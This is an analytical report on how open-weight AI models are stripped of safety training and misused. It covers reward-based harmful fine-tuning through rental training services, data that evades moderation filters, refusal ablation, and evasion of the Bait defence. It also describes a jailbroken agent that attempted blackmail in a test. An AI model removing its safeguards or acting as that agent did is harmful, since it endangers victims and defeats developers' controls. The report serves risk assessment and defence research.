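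Some Chinese organisations now recommend worst-case tests. In November 2026, the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, published guidance for open-weight developers. In that guidance, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release. They want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do with further training.

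The Chinese developer DeepSeek has adopted a weaker requirement. Under a policy published on December 3, 2026, it will retest models without its server-side safety filters before releasing their weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The article does not mention fine-tuning. Removing the filters leaves any refusals trained into the model, so unless DeepSeek removes those too, it will test a model that refuses more requests than the version an attacker would use.

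## Harmful training through a provider's service

OpenAI's simulated attacker had its own training software and a large budget for processors, but an attacker without these can rent the use of someone else's software and processors. Thinking Machines' Tinker service trains open-weight models with one billion to more than a trillion parameters on the company's machines, so the customer needs only an ordinary computer. Renting matters most for the largest models. Dombrowski and colleagues, for example, could not ablate a 405-billion-parameter Llama because of its size. But renting also gives the provider a chance to see what the customer is doing and stop it.

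### Who controls each step

Reward-based training makes a model's attempts at a task more likely if they score above their group's average. The customer and the provider of a training service split the steps of this process. The table compares the split in OpenAI's service, in Tinker, and in the arrangement that Huang and colleagues assumed when designing the defence described below.

| Step | OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning | Arrangement assumed by Huang and colleagues | Tinker |
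|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tasks | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Running the model on them | OpenAI | Provider | Provider, when the customer's program asks |
| Scoring the attempts | Customer writes the grader, OpenAI runs it | Customer | Customer |
| Turning scores into an update | OpenAI | Provider | Customer's method, provider's machines |
| Keeping the trained weights | OpenAI | Provider | Customer can download them |

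OpenAI keeps the most control. Its platform runs the grader, so the company could in principle read the grader and notice that it rewards harm. According to OpenAI, the customer can have the grader score tool calls, so the service can train what an agent does as well as what it writes. On Tinker, the grader can run on the customer's computer, where Tinker's provider can't inspect it.

### A $20 attack

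Huang and colleagues subverted a model's safety training through Tinker for as little as $20. They supplied harmful requests and a grader that gave harmful answers high scores, which the service used to train the model. The table shows their results for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. Another language model scored the harmfulness of gpt-oss-20b's answers to three sets of requests, with higher scores meaning more harm.

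| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 5.34 | 53.00 |
| AdvBench | 0.17 | 67.69 |
| HarmBench | 0.25 | 79.20 |
| Mean of all three | 1.92 | 66.63 |

The paper reports an average of 0.21 before training, but that figure leaves out BeaverTails. The mean of all three is 1.92, so harmfulness rose by 64.7 points, not the reported 66.4. The difference doesn't change the conclusion.

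The harmful effects extended beyond the training requests. The score rose most on the two benchmarks that came from other collections, and the model also began to answer a hacking question of a kind that Huang and colleagues could not find in the training data. Its private reasoning changed too, although the grader had scored only the final answers. Before training, the model reasoned that policy required a refusal, and afterward it planned how to answer.

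All of these scores are for written answers. This experiment rewarded harmful text and did not train the model to take harmful actions, although Huang and colleagues call the attack harmful agentic reinforcement learning. Their only evidence about actions is one example with a different model, Inkling-Small, which they connected to a coding harness and asked to exploit a known software flaw. The original model refused, while the altered version used tools to work through the task and produced a component for the attack.

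Huang and colleagues conclude that the training brought out the model's harmfulness without reducing its coding ability. One run can't support that, because it gives no success rate and there is no comparison of the two versions on harmless tasks. The altered gpt-oss-20b's answer to the hacking question also gives some reason for doubt. The model had no tools, so its reasoning included an invented tool call and result, and it then gave only generic instructions. A judge could rate such an answer as very harmful even if the instructions would not work.

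A better test would have been to run the altered copy of gpt-oss-20b on the tasks that Rodríguez and colleagues used. Their results suggest that gpt-oss-20b is one of the few small open-weight models that show much caution when they act, so the test would have shown how much of that caution the $20 of training removed.

The price also covers only the removal of refusals, the first of OpenAI's two stages, and not the training meant to add skill.

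### Rewards compared with examples

An attacker who trains with rewards needs a list of harmful requests and a model that scores harmfulness, but doesn't need to collect harmful answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Buncher*, tested whether this convenience has a drawback for the attacker. They trained three small open-weight models on the same harmful requests, once with rewards and three times with example answers at different strengths, using about the same computing power each time.

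The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column comes from questions about hazardous science and hacking, reworded to make the malicious purpose explicit. A model scores well only if it complies and answers correctly.

| Training | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | School maths | Malicious expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 89% | 15% |
| Examples, gentle | 23% | 88% | 30% |
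| Examples, medium | 38% | 33% | 52% |
| Examples, strong | 44% | 49% | 12% |
| Rewards | 45% | 89% | 65% |

Gentle training on examples preserved the model's maths ability but left most of its refusals in place, while stronger training removed more refusals but badly damaged its maths. Training with rewards removed as many refusals as the strongest example-based run, with almost no loss of ability.

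This is probably because example-based training makes a model imitate someone else's answers, including their faults, while reward-based training strengthens answers the model already produces. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the quality of the example answers, and an attacker with better ones might see a smaller loss of skill. But the result agrees with OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, and may help explain why the models that Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned lost skill.

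None of these tests involved tools. Lost ability would probably matter even more in a long agent task, so the advantage of rewards could be larger there, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### What providers screen

The usual safeguard on a fine-tuning service is a filter on the training data, which catches crude attempts. In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) submitted openly harmful examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o, and OpenAI blocked the job.

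They then tried data with no harmful content, pairing ordinary requests with ordinary answers in a way that weakened the link between starting to refuse and actually refusing. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.2% of this data and 9.8% of the harmless dataset they built it from, so it could barely tell the two apart. After training, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 57% of 300 harmful requests, up from 8.6%. Claude 3 Haiku, which they trained through Amazon's cloud service, rose from 1.3% to 72%.

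OpenAI paid Kazdan and colleagues a bug bounty for reporting the problem. Two older methods that also used harmless-looking data had failed on GPT-4o, leaving it less harmful than before training. Kazdan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI moderated fine-tuned models more strictly. The test covered only written answers, and both models are now old. But the weakness is more general, since no filter on training data can stop harm that comes from harmless data. Hahm and colleagues found this unintentionally when training on ordinary coding demonstrations removed most of Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusals.

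Reward-based fine-tuning creates a different gap, because the harmful preference is in the grader and the training file need not contain any harmful answers. A filter could still detect the harmful requests, but an attacker may need very few of them. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which rewards on a single prompt were enough to remove a model's safety training.

OpenAI therefore checks the finished model as well as the data. According to its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI automatically screens the training and test files, then assesses the trained model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many answers fail. The same screening applies to a model that the customer saves by pausing a job.

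This check should catch a model like the altered gpt-oss-20b, which answers harmful questions freely. It looks much weaker against a malicious agent, because its categories describe kinds of content and none covers what a model does with tools. Gupta and colleagues found that a model that refuses a request in chat may still act on it with tools. A customer who rewarded harmful tool calls while leaving written refusals alone might therefore produce an agent that passes the check. OpenAI also tells customers which categories a model failed, which helps honest customers fix mistakes but also helps dishonest ones try again.

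Few customers can still use this service. OpenAI closed it to new customers in May 2026 and, according to its schedule, stopped accepting training jobs on July 2 from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Microsoft kept some of OpenAI's models open to training for longer. It said that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and that training of GPT-4o would continue until at least the end of September. Its screening follows the same pattern. According to the March 2025 documentation for its Azure cloud service, a job fails if the training data contains harmful content above a set severity, and Microsoft tests the trained model before the customer can deploy it.

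Thinking Machines relies more on its contract. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) forbid fraud, malicious code and uses that promote violence, let the company suspend an account at once, and give it "the right (but not the obligation) to monitor" what customers do. Huang and colleagues completed their training run despite any monitoring the company did. They say they deleted the altered model and would inform providers before publishing.

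In a January 2024 policy brief, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued that a closed model that customers can fine-tune is much closer in risk to an open one than policy debates assumed. Kazdan and colleagues' results support this with respect to refusals. But a provider that keeps the weights can still withdraw a harmful model, and OpenAI has now withdrawn most of its fine-tuning service.

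### Planting harmful answers

Huang and colleagues propose a defence for services on which the provider can't read the grader. They call it Bait, and it works by testing what the grader rewards. Before offering the service, the provider trains a model of its own to give harmful answers. During a customer's training run, it replaces some of the customer's model's answers with answers from the harmful one and sends the whole group to the customer for scoring, without revealing which are which. It then calculates

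reward divergence = average reward of the planted answers − average reward of the model's own answers

If the result is zero or more, the provider treats the grader as harmful and reverses the sign of every reward in the group. The update uses only the model's own answers, so the model is never trained on the planted ones.

Suppose a group has eight answers to a harmful request, two of them planted, and the customer scores each from 0 to 10. The planted answers get 9 and 8, an average of 8.5. The model's own six answers are mostly refusals and get 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4, an average of 1. The reward divergence is 7.5, so the provider reverses the rewards. Without the reversal, the answer that scored 4 would be three points above the model's average, and training would make answers like it more common. With the reversal, that answer is three points below the average and the refusals that scored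 0 are one point above it, so training on the customer's scores makes the model more likely to refuse.

Suppose the task is a harmless puzzle that gives a reward of 1 for a correct solution. The model solves it in three of its six attempts, and both planted answers are wrong. The divergence is −0.5, and the provider does not change the rewards.

Tinker doesn't let customers change how the company runs and updates the model, so Huang and colleagues could not install Bait on it. They instead built a testbed and trained small models on a mixture of harmful requests and one of three harmless tasks: EZPoints, a card game with arithmetic; AlfWorld, a simulated household in which the agent fetches and moves objects; or WebShop, a simulated online shop.

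| Harmless task | Harmfulness without Bait | Harmfulness with Bait | Task accuracy without Bait | Task accuracy with Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZPoints | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| AlfWorld | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| WebShop | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

Bait cut harmfulness by 22 to 45 points and left accuracy almost unchanged. On EZPoints, it kept harmfulness at 6.75, the level before training. The AlfWorld and WebShop results are less reliable because they are averages of three runs with spreads of ±11.5 and ±14.0, so some defended models were probably much more harmful than the average.

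The same small language model also supplied the harmful rewards and judged the results. A model trained on a grader's rewards will tend to score highly with that grader, so the figures without a defence may exaggerate how harmful the models became. The largest model tested, with 8 billion parameters, reached only 11.2 without any defence, so Bait had little harm to prevent.

The undefended WebShop models are the closest the study comes to a malicious agent. They learned to shop about as well as the defended models but became much more likely to answer harmful questions. Huang and colleagues measured shopping and harmfulness separately, so it is unknown whether the models would have used their shopping skills for fraud.

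### Mistakes and evasion

Bait wrongly flags many harmless graders early in training. At first the model fails nearly every harmless task, so its own answers and the planted ones all earn zero, the divergence is zero, and the provider treats the grader as harmful. This happened in up to 75% of harmless groups at the start, but it did little damage because reversing a set of zeros changes nothing.

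That explanation doesn't cover every case. If the model solves a puzzle in one of six attempts and one of two planted answers happens to be right, the divergence is positive and Bait penalises the model's only correct solution. Accuracy barely changed in the experiments, so this was probably rare, but a provider with thousands of customers would want to know how often it happens on their tasks.

Misses matter more for safety. Against the plain attack, Bait failed to flag fewer than 10% of harmful groups. Huang and colleagues also derive a theoretical limit:

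chance of a miss ≤ 2 × exp(−nβ² ÷ 2C²)

In this formula, n is the smaller of the number of planted answers and the number of the model's own answers, β is the expected reward divergence under a harmful grader, and C is the highest possible reward. With six planted answers, a ten-point scale and an expected divergence of 7, the limit is 46%, far above the rate in the experiments. If the divergence were half as large, the limit would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. The divergence should also shrink as a model becomes more harmful, because its own answers start to receive the same rewards as the planted ones. The defence therefore depends on detecting the attack while the model still refuses harmful requests.

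A customer who knows about Bait could try to guess which answers are planted and mark them down. Huang and colleagues built such an attack, which assumes the highest-scoring answers are planted. At best it raised the share of harmful groups that escaped detection to about 30%, but the trained model did not become more harmful. Some of the highest-scoring answers are the customer's own model's first harmful attempts, and marking those down teaches the model not to repeat them. Even with Bait switched off, the attack lowered the final harmfulness score from 28.6 to 18.9.

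The number of planted answers also matters. The evasive attack produced a score of 13.7 when the provider planted one answer per group and 6.2 when it planted six. This was a single attack, designed by the same people who designed the defence, and they leave other attempts to future work. A customer who found another way to recognise planted answers would do better.

Running the harmful model alongside the customer's added 3.8% to computing time and 47% to memory use. Fitting Bait into Tinker as it exists would be harder than providing these extra resources. Bait relies on the provider to turn the rewards into updates, but Thinking Machines leaves that calculation to the customer and advertises "full control over the training loop". The company would have to take back some of this control or look for the same warning signs in the instructions that customers send.

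Bait also targets only one of a malicious trainer's two aims. It can detect a grader that prefers harmful answers to refusals, but it would probably miss one that rewards solving hacking puzzles, like the one in OpenAI's second stage, because the planted answers would solve fewer puzzles than a capable model does. Security companies have good reasons to train models this way, so a provider could not tell from the rewards alone whether a customer is malicious.

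### When the weights are public

All of these protections are part of the provider's training software. Someone who downloads a model can train it with their own software, scoring the answers privately and making the updates themselves, so a provider cannot plant an answer or reverse a reward. Anyone with suitable hardware can download gpt-oss-20b and Inkling-Small, the two models in Huang and colleagues' demonstrations, so blocking the attack on Tinker would mainly have inconvenienced a determined attacker rather than denied them access.

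The same limit weakens one of the arguments for training services. Thinking Machines describes them as an intermediate stage, riskier than offering a model through an interface but safer than publishing it, because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. The provider can do this only while the weights stay on its machines, and Tinker's customers can download theirs.

Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to downloaded copies of the models as well as to Tinker. It forbids using the models to create cyberweapons and removing their built-in safeguards to produce prohibited content. The company has no technical means of enforcing these rules on a private computer.

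Feng, Wang and colleagues tried to build the protection into the weights instead. Reward-based training reinforces some of a model's answers to a request over others. Their method, Token Buncher, trains the model beforehand to answer harmful requests in nearly the same way every time, so there is little difference to reinforce. It also adds small disturbances that grow if someone pushes the model toward unlikely answers, so that a successful attack would damage the model's abilities. Feng and colleagues report that this cut harmfulness after reward-based attacks by 52% on average, compared with 6% for earlier defences. They assume an attacker who has the resources for fine-tuning but not for a full repeat of the model's later training. A provider can repair such a defence on its own service if someone breaks it, but it cannot change copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

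## Modified models in circulation and reported misuse

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, lists thousands of models that people have altered to refuse fewer requests. Their availability doesn't show that criminals use them, and a criminal who does use one may have downloaded it already modified. There is good public evidence of how many modified models exist, patchy evidence of criminal use, and very little evidence of criminals fine-tuning agents themselves.

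### Counting modified models

In 2024, Lermen and colleagues found 771 models on Hugging Face labelled "abliterated". *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story published by Michigan Public, put the total at about 600 in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026. Depending on which 2024 count is used, the number grew eight to ten times in roughly two years.

Wider searches find about twice as many. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced how models on Hugging Face descended from one another and identified 11,598 as "uncensored". 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a keyword search, sorted the results with a language model, and found 12,360 entries connected with removing safeguards.

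| Count | Date | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 2024 | Models labelled "abliterated" | 771 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated" | Over 6,000 |
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Models without safeguards, whether or not someone removed them, and copies | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Altered models, copies, merged models and harmful datasets | 12,360 |

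Only the two counts of "abliterated" models are comparable. That label refers to one method, refusal ablation, and Lin and colleagues identified just 548 models made that way. Their "uncensored" category also includes models fine-tuned to comply and models that never had safeguards. They single out Mistral-7B-v0.1 for its 19 million downloads, but the French company Mistral released that model without safeguards. Comparing 771 with 11,598 would mistake a change of definition for fifteenfold growth.

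Most entries in the two larger counts are copies. 10a Labs found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed versions, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Copying also makes a model hard to withdraw. One account that had published 936 of the compressed versions has disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models remain available elsewhere. Altered models are still a tiny part of Hugging Face, which hosted more than 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design*.

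The alterations work, at least in chat. In tests by Lin and colleagues, models trained or fine-tuned to be uncensored answered 78% of harmful prompts, compared with 21% for the models they came from. Ablated models answered 68%, compared with 13% for their originals. None of the counts measures how well the models use tools. According to 10a Labs, 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop. The altered 8-billion-parameter Llama that David and Gervais tested failed at using tools in most of its runs, so many of these models may make poor agents.

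After a programmer released software in late 2025 that automates refusal ablation, the number of new altered models published each month rose from about 89 to about 338. Applications built on such models had started to multiply several months earlier, when software for running models at home made the models easier to install. Ease of installation therefore seems to matter more for use than the number of models available.

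10a Labs found 1,643 of these applications on GitHub and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues had found 229 and judged only 14 (6%) malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling. The 25% is less certain because 10a Labs used a single pass by a language model and did not measure its accuracy. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review every case.

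The hacking tools that 10a Labs examined ran on ordinary altered models from the same supply. The developers adapted the tools for crime through prompts, tool connections and interface design, without modifying the models further. Someone who wants to build a malicious agent can therefore use a model that others have already altered.

### What hosting platforms forbid

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits material designed to gain unauthorised access to systems and material that generates malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, a service that archives company policies. The policy also includes a duty, apparently aimed at users in Australia, to reduce the risk that an upload could produce child abuse or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face can remove content and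 close accounts.

A model trained to break into computers would clearly fall under these rules. A general-purpose model that refuses nothing is a harder case because it also has honest uses, such as simulating a terrorist attack, which police may do. Lin and colleagues treat uploading uncensored models as a violation of the policy, yet thousands remain on Hugging Face. They note that the site acts only after a user reports a model.

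GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans projects designed to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or intimate images of people without their consent. Fraud and hacking are not on that list, though other GitHub rules may cover them.

Enforcement on one site can also push models to another. In 2025, Civitai, a site for image-generating models, banned models that depict real people. Its users organised to save them and re-uploaded about 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they studied were also on other hosting platforms.

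### An early blackmail experiment

In a spring 2024 experiment, Lermen, who later led the ablation study of Llama 3.1, gave a web browser and an email account to a jailbroken version of Command R+, an open-weight model that Cohere had trained to use tools. Lermen saw no refusals. The agent looked for damaging information about a public figure, tried to blackmail a professor for cryptocurrency, and sent abuse to Lermen. Every message went to Lermen's own accounts, so there were no victims.

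The agent found old accusations against the professor and wrote threats based on them. Lermen doubted that it could handle a target who asked intelligent questions. It also tended to call several tools at once, so it sometimes sent an email before reading the web page the email was supposed to draw on. Lermen thought it was significantly worse at using tools than the GPT-4 models of the time.

Lermen demonstrated three tasks, gave no success rates, and kept the method and the harness private. The demonstration showed that someone could build such an agent with a jailbreak and without harmful fine-tuning, but it is not evidence that a criminal had done so.

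### Criminal AI services

Sellers on criminal markets advertise private AI models that never refuse, but at least two of these products relied on jailbroken commercial models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes Xanthorox, an underground toolkit that presents itself as self-hosted AI. Google found in a February 2026 threat report that Xanthorox used jailbroken commercial models. According to Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, the security company ThreatDown reached a similar conclusion about Kriminal, a subscription chatbot for criminals that resells jailbroken access to the commercial model Grok.

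These cases are a reason to distrust the advertisements generally. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that Luciferus, another subscription service, appeared on a hacking forum as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The security company Sophos found that Luciferus could generate malware, but that alone doesn't show whether the service runs an altered open-weight model.

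Some criminals are interested in open-weight models. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums, collected 16,106 listings and found 32 that involved uncensored models. About 20 promoted finished applications, and in the others experienced users explained how to build a private one. The search used the names of known models, so it would have missed any seller who kept the model's name secret.

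Michigan Public's story adds two anecdotes. On a cybercrime forum, a user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended the software that automates refusal ablation. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. The first anecdote is closer to a case of building a malicious agent, but the recommendation alone isn't evidence that anyone followed it.

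### Attacks that used agents

Criminal use of agents is much better documented than criminal use of altered models. In July 2026, researchers described a campaign called JadePuffer as the first ransomware attack run by AI agents (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*). In October, *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that ransomware criminals had used AI workflows, with a human approving the steps, against an estimated 62 organisations. In November, Acronis' *BOSSAI* described one operator who directed 12 agents at organisations in 11 countries. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an attack on European schools that combined a human operator with an agent.

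IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) summarises what the security company CloudSEK found on a server that a criminal working with the Rhysida ransomware group had left open to the internet. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, handled reconnaissance and tools and kept notes so that a new session could continue the work. A person chose the targets and approved sensitive actions. Most of the attacks failed, and those that succeeded relied on leaked passwords and one unpatched flaw.

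OpenCode can run many different models, so its presence on the server doesn't show which model was used or whether anyone had altered it. Criminals can also avoid refusals without changing a model's weights, for example by jailbreaking a commercial model or describing a break-in as an authorised security test. Some open-weight models refuse little of this work even when unmodified, as UK AISI and CAISI found with Kimi K3.

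### An altered model in a propaganda network

The strongest public evidence that an altered open-weight model has been misused comes from a Russian influence operation that did not involve an agent. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes a covert network that set up more than 300 websites in 2025, mostly posing as local news outlets, and used a language model to rewrite articles from real outlets. Recorded Future judges it very likely that the network runs uncensored models on its own servers, probably a version of Meta's Llama 3 with about 8 billion parameters.

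The evidence that the operator ran a Llama model locally is circumstantial but fairly good. One article was published with a stray reply from the model, which gave a knowledge cutoff close to Llama's. A television interview with the probable operator, an American in Moscow named John Mark Dougan, showed code that called software for running models locally. The Llama version is less certain, because the cutoff dates that models give are often wrong.

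Dougan also said in January 2025 that he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to fine-tune Western models on. This is the clearest sign in these cases that a malicious actor wanted to do its own fine-tuning, but the request doesn't prove that the training took place. Its purpose was to give the models a Russian point of view, and nothing suggests that Dougan wanted to train them to act as agents.

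The model also worked badly. Some articles went online with its requests for clearer instructions still in them, and it seems to have struggled to produce text in the format its operators needed. Recorded Future suggests that removing safeguards can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, but this model's small size could explain the problem equally well.

### What investigators can't see

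Many of these cases came to light because the perpetrators were careless or a provider was monitoring its service. The Rhysida affiliate left a server open, and CopyCop published its model's mistakes. Google can detect abuse through its customers' accounts, but a modified model running on a private computer leaves no such record. The public evidence is therefore bound to overrepresent commercial models and careless criminals.

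That could explain why so many reported cases involve jailbreaks. But Xanthorox and Kriminal relied on commercial models even though they had a strong business reason to run private ones, which no provider can switch off. Open-weight models were probably less capable or more trouble to run, at least for those two services. This reason for avoiding them should weaken as open-weight agents improve.

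Even a complete log of an attack might not show whether the model was fine-tuned. A fine-tuned model stealing a password makes much the same tool calls as an unaltered model that has been jailbroken. Investigators would probably need to find the weights or the training data, or hear about the training from the person who did it.

Download figures are a poor measure of misuse. Automated systems can download the same model repeatedly, and a single copy can supply a whole criminal group. Downloads also don't show whether someone wanted to write erotic fiction or commit a crime. Judging by how publishers describe their models, fiction is far more common. Lin and colleagues found 3,446 uncensored models advertised for sexual role-play and 413 for offensive hacking.

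### Predictions about a first major attack

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* in October 2026. The paper considers how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major terrorist attack that uses AI and involves hacking or biological or chemical weapons. No such attack has happened. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

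The predictions are falsifiable, which is a merit because much writing about AI terrorism is too vague to be proved wrong. But nobody can score predictions about the first attack until one happens, and a single event will be a weak test of the reasoning behind them. It would also be a mistake to read the nine predictions as one story. If, for illustration, each had a 70% chance of coming true and they were independent, all nine would come true only about 4% of the time.

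The forecasts also can't fill the gaps in the record of actual misuse, because predictions about a terrorist attack of this kind are little help in estimating how common fraud by altered agents already is. Such an attack would be rare and conspicuous, whereas an altered agent that sends fraudulent emails might go unnoticed for years.

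## What the evidence means for releasing open-weight agents

A developer deciding whether to publish an agent's weights can't wait for a full record of misuse, because much of it may never come to light. The usual argument for caution has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's refusals at little cost.
2. The altered model keeps most of its skill.
3. The developer can't recall the weights or repair their safeguards later.

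Conclusion: the developer should judge the model by what it could do with its refusals gone.

The conclusion is about how to assess a release, and a model that could do little harm without its refusals would pass. Testing a model without its refusals is a minimum, because Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss to be better at harmful tasks before testing it. Britain's AI Security Institute accepts most of the reasoning. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse and the loss of control after release as permanent.

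### Safeguards that resist removal

Every serious attempt described so far has removed the model's refusals cheaply, including a training run that cost $20. This would change only if developers could build safeguards that survive later changes to the weights, a property called tamper resistance.

The best-known early attempt was TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They first scrambled the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. Then, in each of 750 rounds, they simulated short fine-tuning attacks on the model, measured how much knowledge the attacks recovered, and adjusted the original weights so that such attacks would recover less. A second term in the calculation penalised damage to ordinary skills:

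training loss = a × (knowledge recovered after simulated attacks) + b × (damage to ordinary skills)

The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. RMU is an earlier method for removing knowledge. The scores after tampering are averages over 24 to 26 attacks, most of them 500 training steps long.

| Dangerous subject | No defence | RMU, after tampering | TAR, after tampering | General knowledge, before and after adding TAR |
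|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept the targeted knowledge suppressed much better than RMU did, but it lowered general knowledge by 10.6 points on average. It helped much less with refusals. After tampering, attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against ordinary refusal training.

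Developers of such defences usually choose which attacks to test them against. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH* to provide a common test. They ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, including five published versions of Llama with added defences. They tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. A grader rated written answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1.

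Every model reached a worst-case harmfulness score of at least 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. A few trials on larger models gave 0.86 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.93 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, so size offered no protection. The published TAR model scored 0.12 lower than undefended Llama, but its knowledge score before any attack was 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for undefended Llama. Some of that drop came from ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

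Hossain and colleagues also tried much weaker attacks, with few steps and little harmful data. One defence, Booster, cut the harmfulness of a Qwen model attacked this way from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore be useful against the accidental loss of caution that Hahm and colleagues found, even though they don't stop a determined attacker.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, took a different approach, adding a component that blocks learning from harmful examples. Fine-tuning works by sending an error signal backward through the model to show how each weight should change. Their component sits after the last layer and stops the signal when an example looks harmful. To recognise one, it measures how much of the model's internal representation points in directions that known harmful examples don't use:

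ratio = size of the part in unused directions ÷ size of the whole representation

Suppose a representation has only two numbers and known harmful examples use only the first. A harmful example at (3, 0) has a ratio of 0, and a similar one at (3, 0.3) has a ratio of about 0.1. A harmless example at (3, 4) has a ratio of 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. With a threshold of 0.15, the component blocks both harmful examples and lets the harmless one train the model.

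In tests on two models and three datasets, harmful fine-tuning raised attack success to between 22% and 78% in undefended models, while protected models stayed at their original 1% to 7%. On the hardest dataset, however, the defence also blocked 21% to 31% of safe examples.

The assumptions are much stronger than an ordinary open release would justify. Huang, Zeng and colleagues assume that the attacker has about 100 harmful examples and doesn't delete, bypass or retrain the protected component. In the main tests, the same examples were used to build the component or set its threshold. The researchers acknowledge that unfamiliar kinds of harmful data can get through and gradually weaken the protection. The tests also left out refusal ablation, which edits the weights without an error signal for the component to block, and training with rewards.

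All three studies scored text, either multiple-choice answers or written replies. They provide little evidence about tool use, where a harmful example may look like an ordinary one. A call that sends a fraudulent email has the same form as one that sends an invoice.

### Skill, copies and recall

There is good evidence that models keep their knowledge and their skill at short tasks after malicious fine-tuning, but the evidence for long tasks is weaker. For every model, Hossain and colleagues found effective attacks that stayed within their limit on lost ability. When they dropped the limit, the most harmful version of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%, so the attacker's care evidently matters. One of the ready-made derivatives that David and Gervais tested could barely use its tools.

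For a release decision, the most capable altered copy matters more than the average one, because whoever makes it can publish it for others to download. Developers can reasonably assume that a model keeps its skill when its refusals are removed, unless their own careful attempt to remove them shows otherwise.

Nobody can recall published weights, but the largest models may be easier to control. A 3-trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 3,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, while gpt-oss-120b needs 80. Most people who want to run the larger model will probably rent hardware or use a hosting company, and those companies can monitor and refuse customers. If smaller models had similar skill, people could run them without these companies.

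### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what existing models make possible, while absolute risk is the total danger once the model is out. OpenAI considered both for gpt-oss when it compared the model with other open models in biology and with its own "High" threshold.

Judging each release only by what it adds can let the danger grow a lot through small steps. In an invented example, the best open-weight agent completes a certain kind of break-in on 5% of attempts, and every developer follows the rule that a new release may raise the best available rate by no more than a fifth.

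| Releases so far | Success rate | Points added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | |
| 1 | 6.0% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 10.4% | 1.7 |
| 8 | 21.5% | 3.6 |
| 12 | 44.6% | 7.4 |

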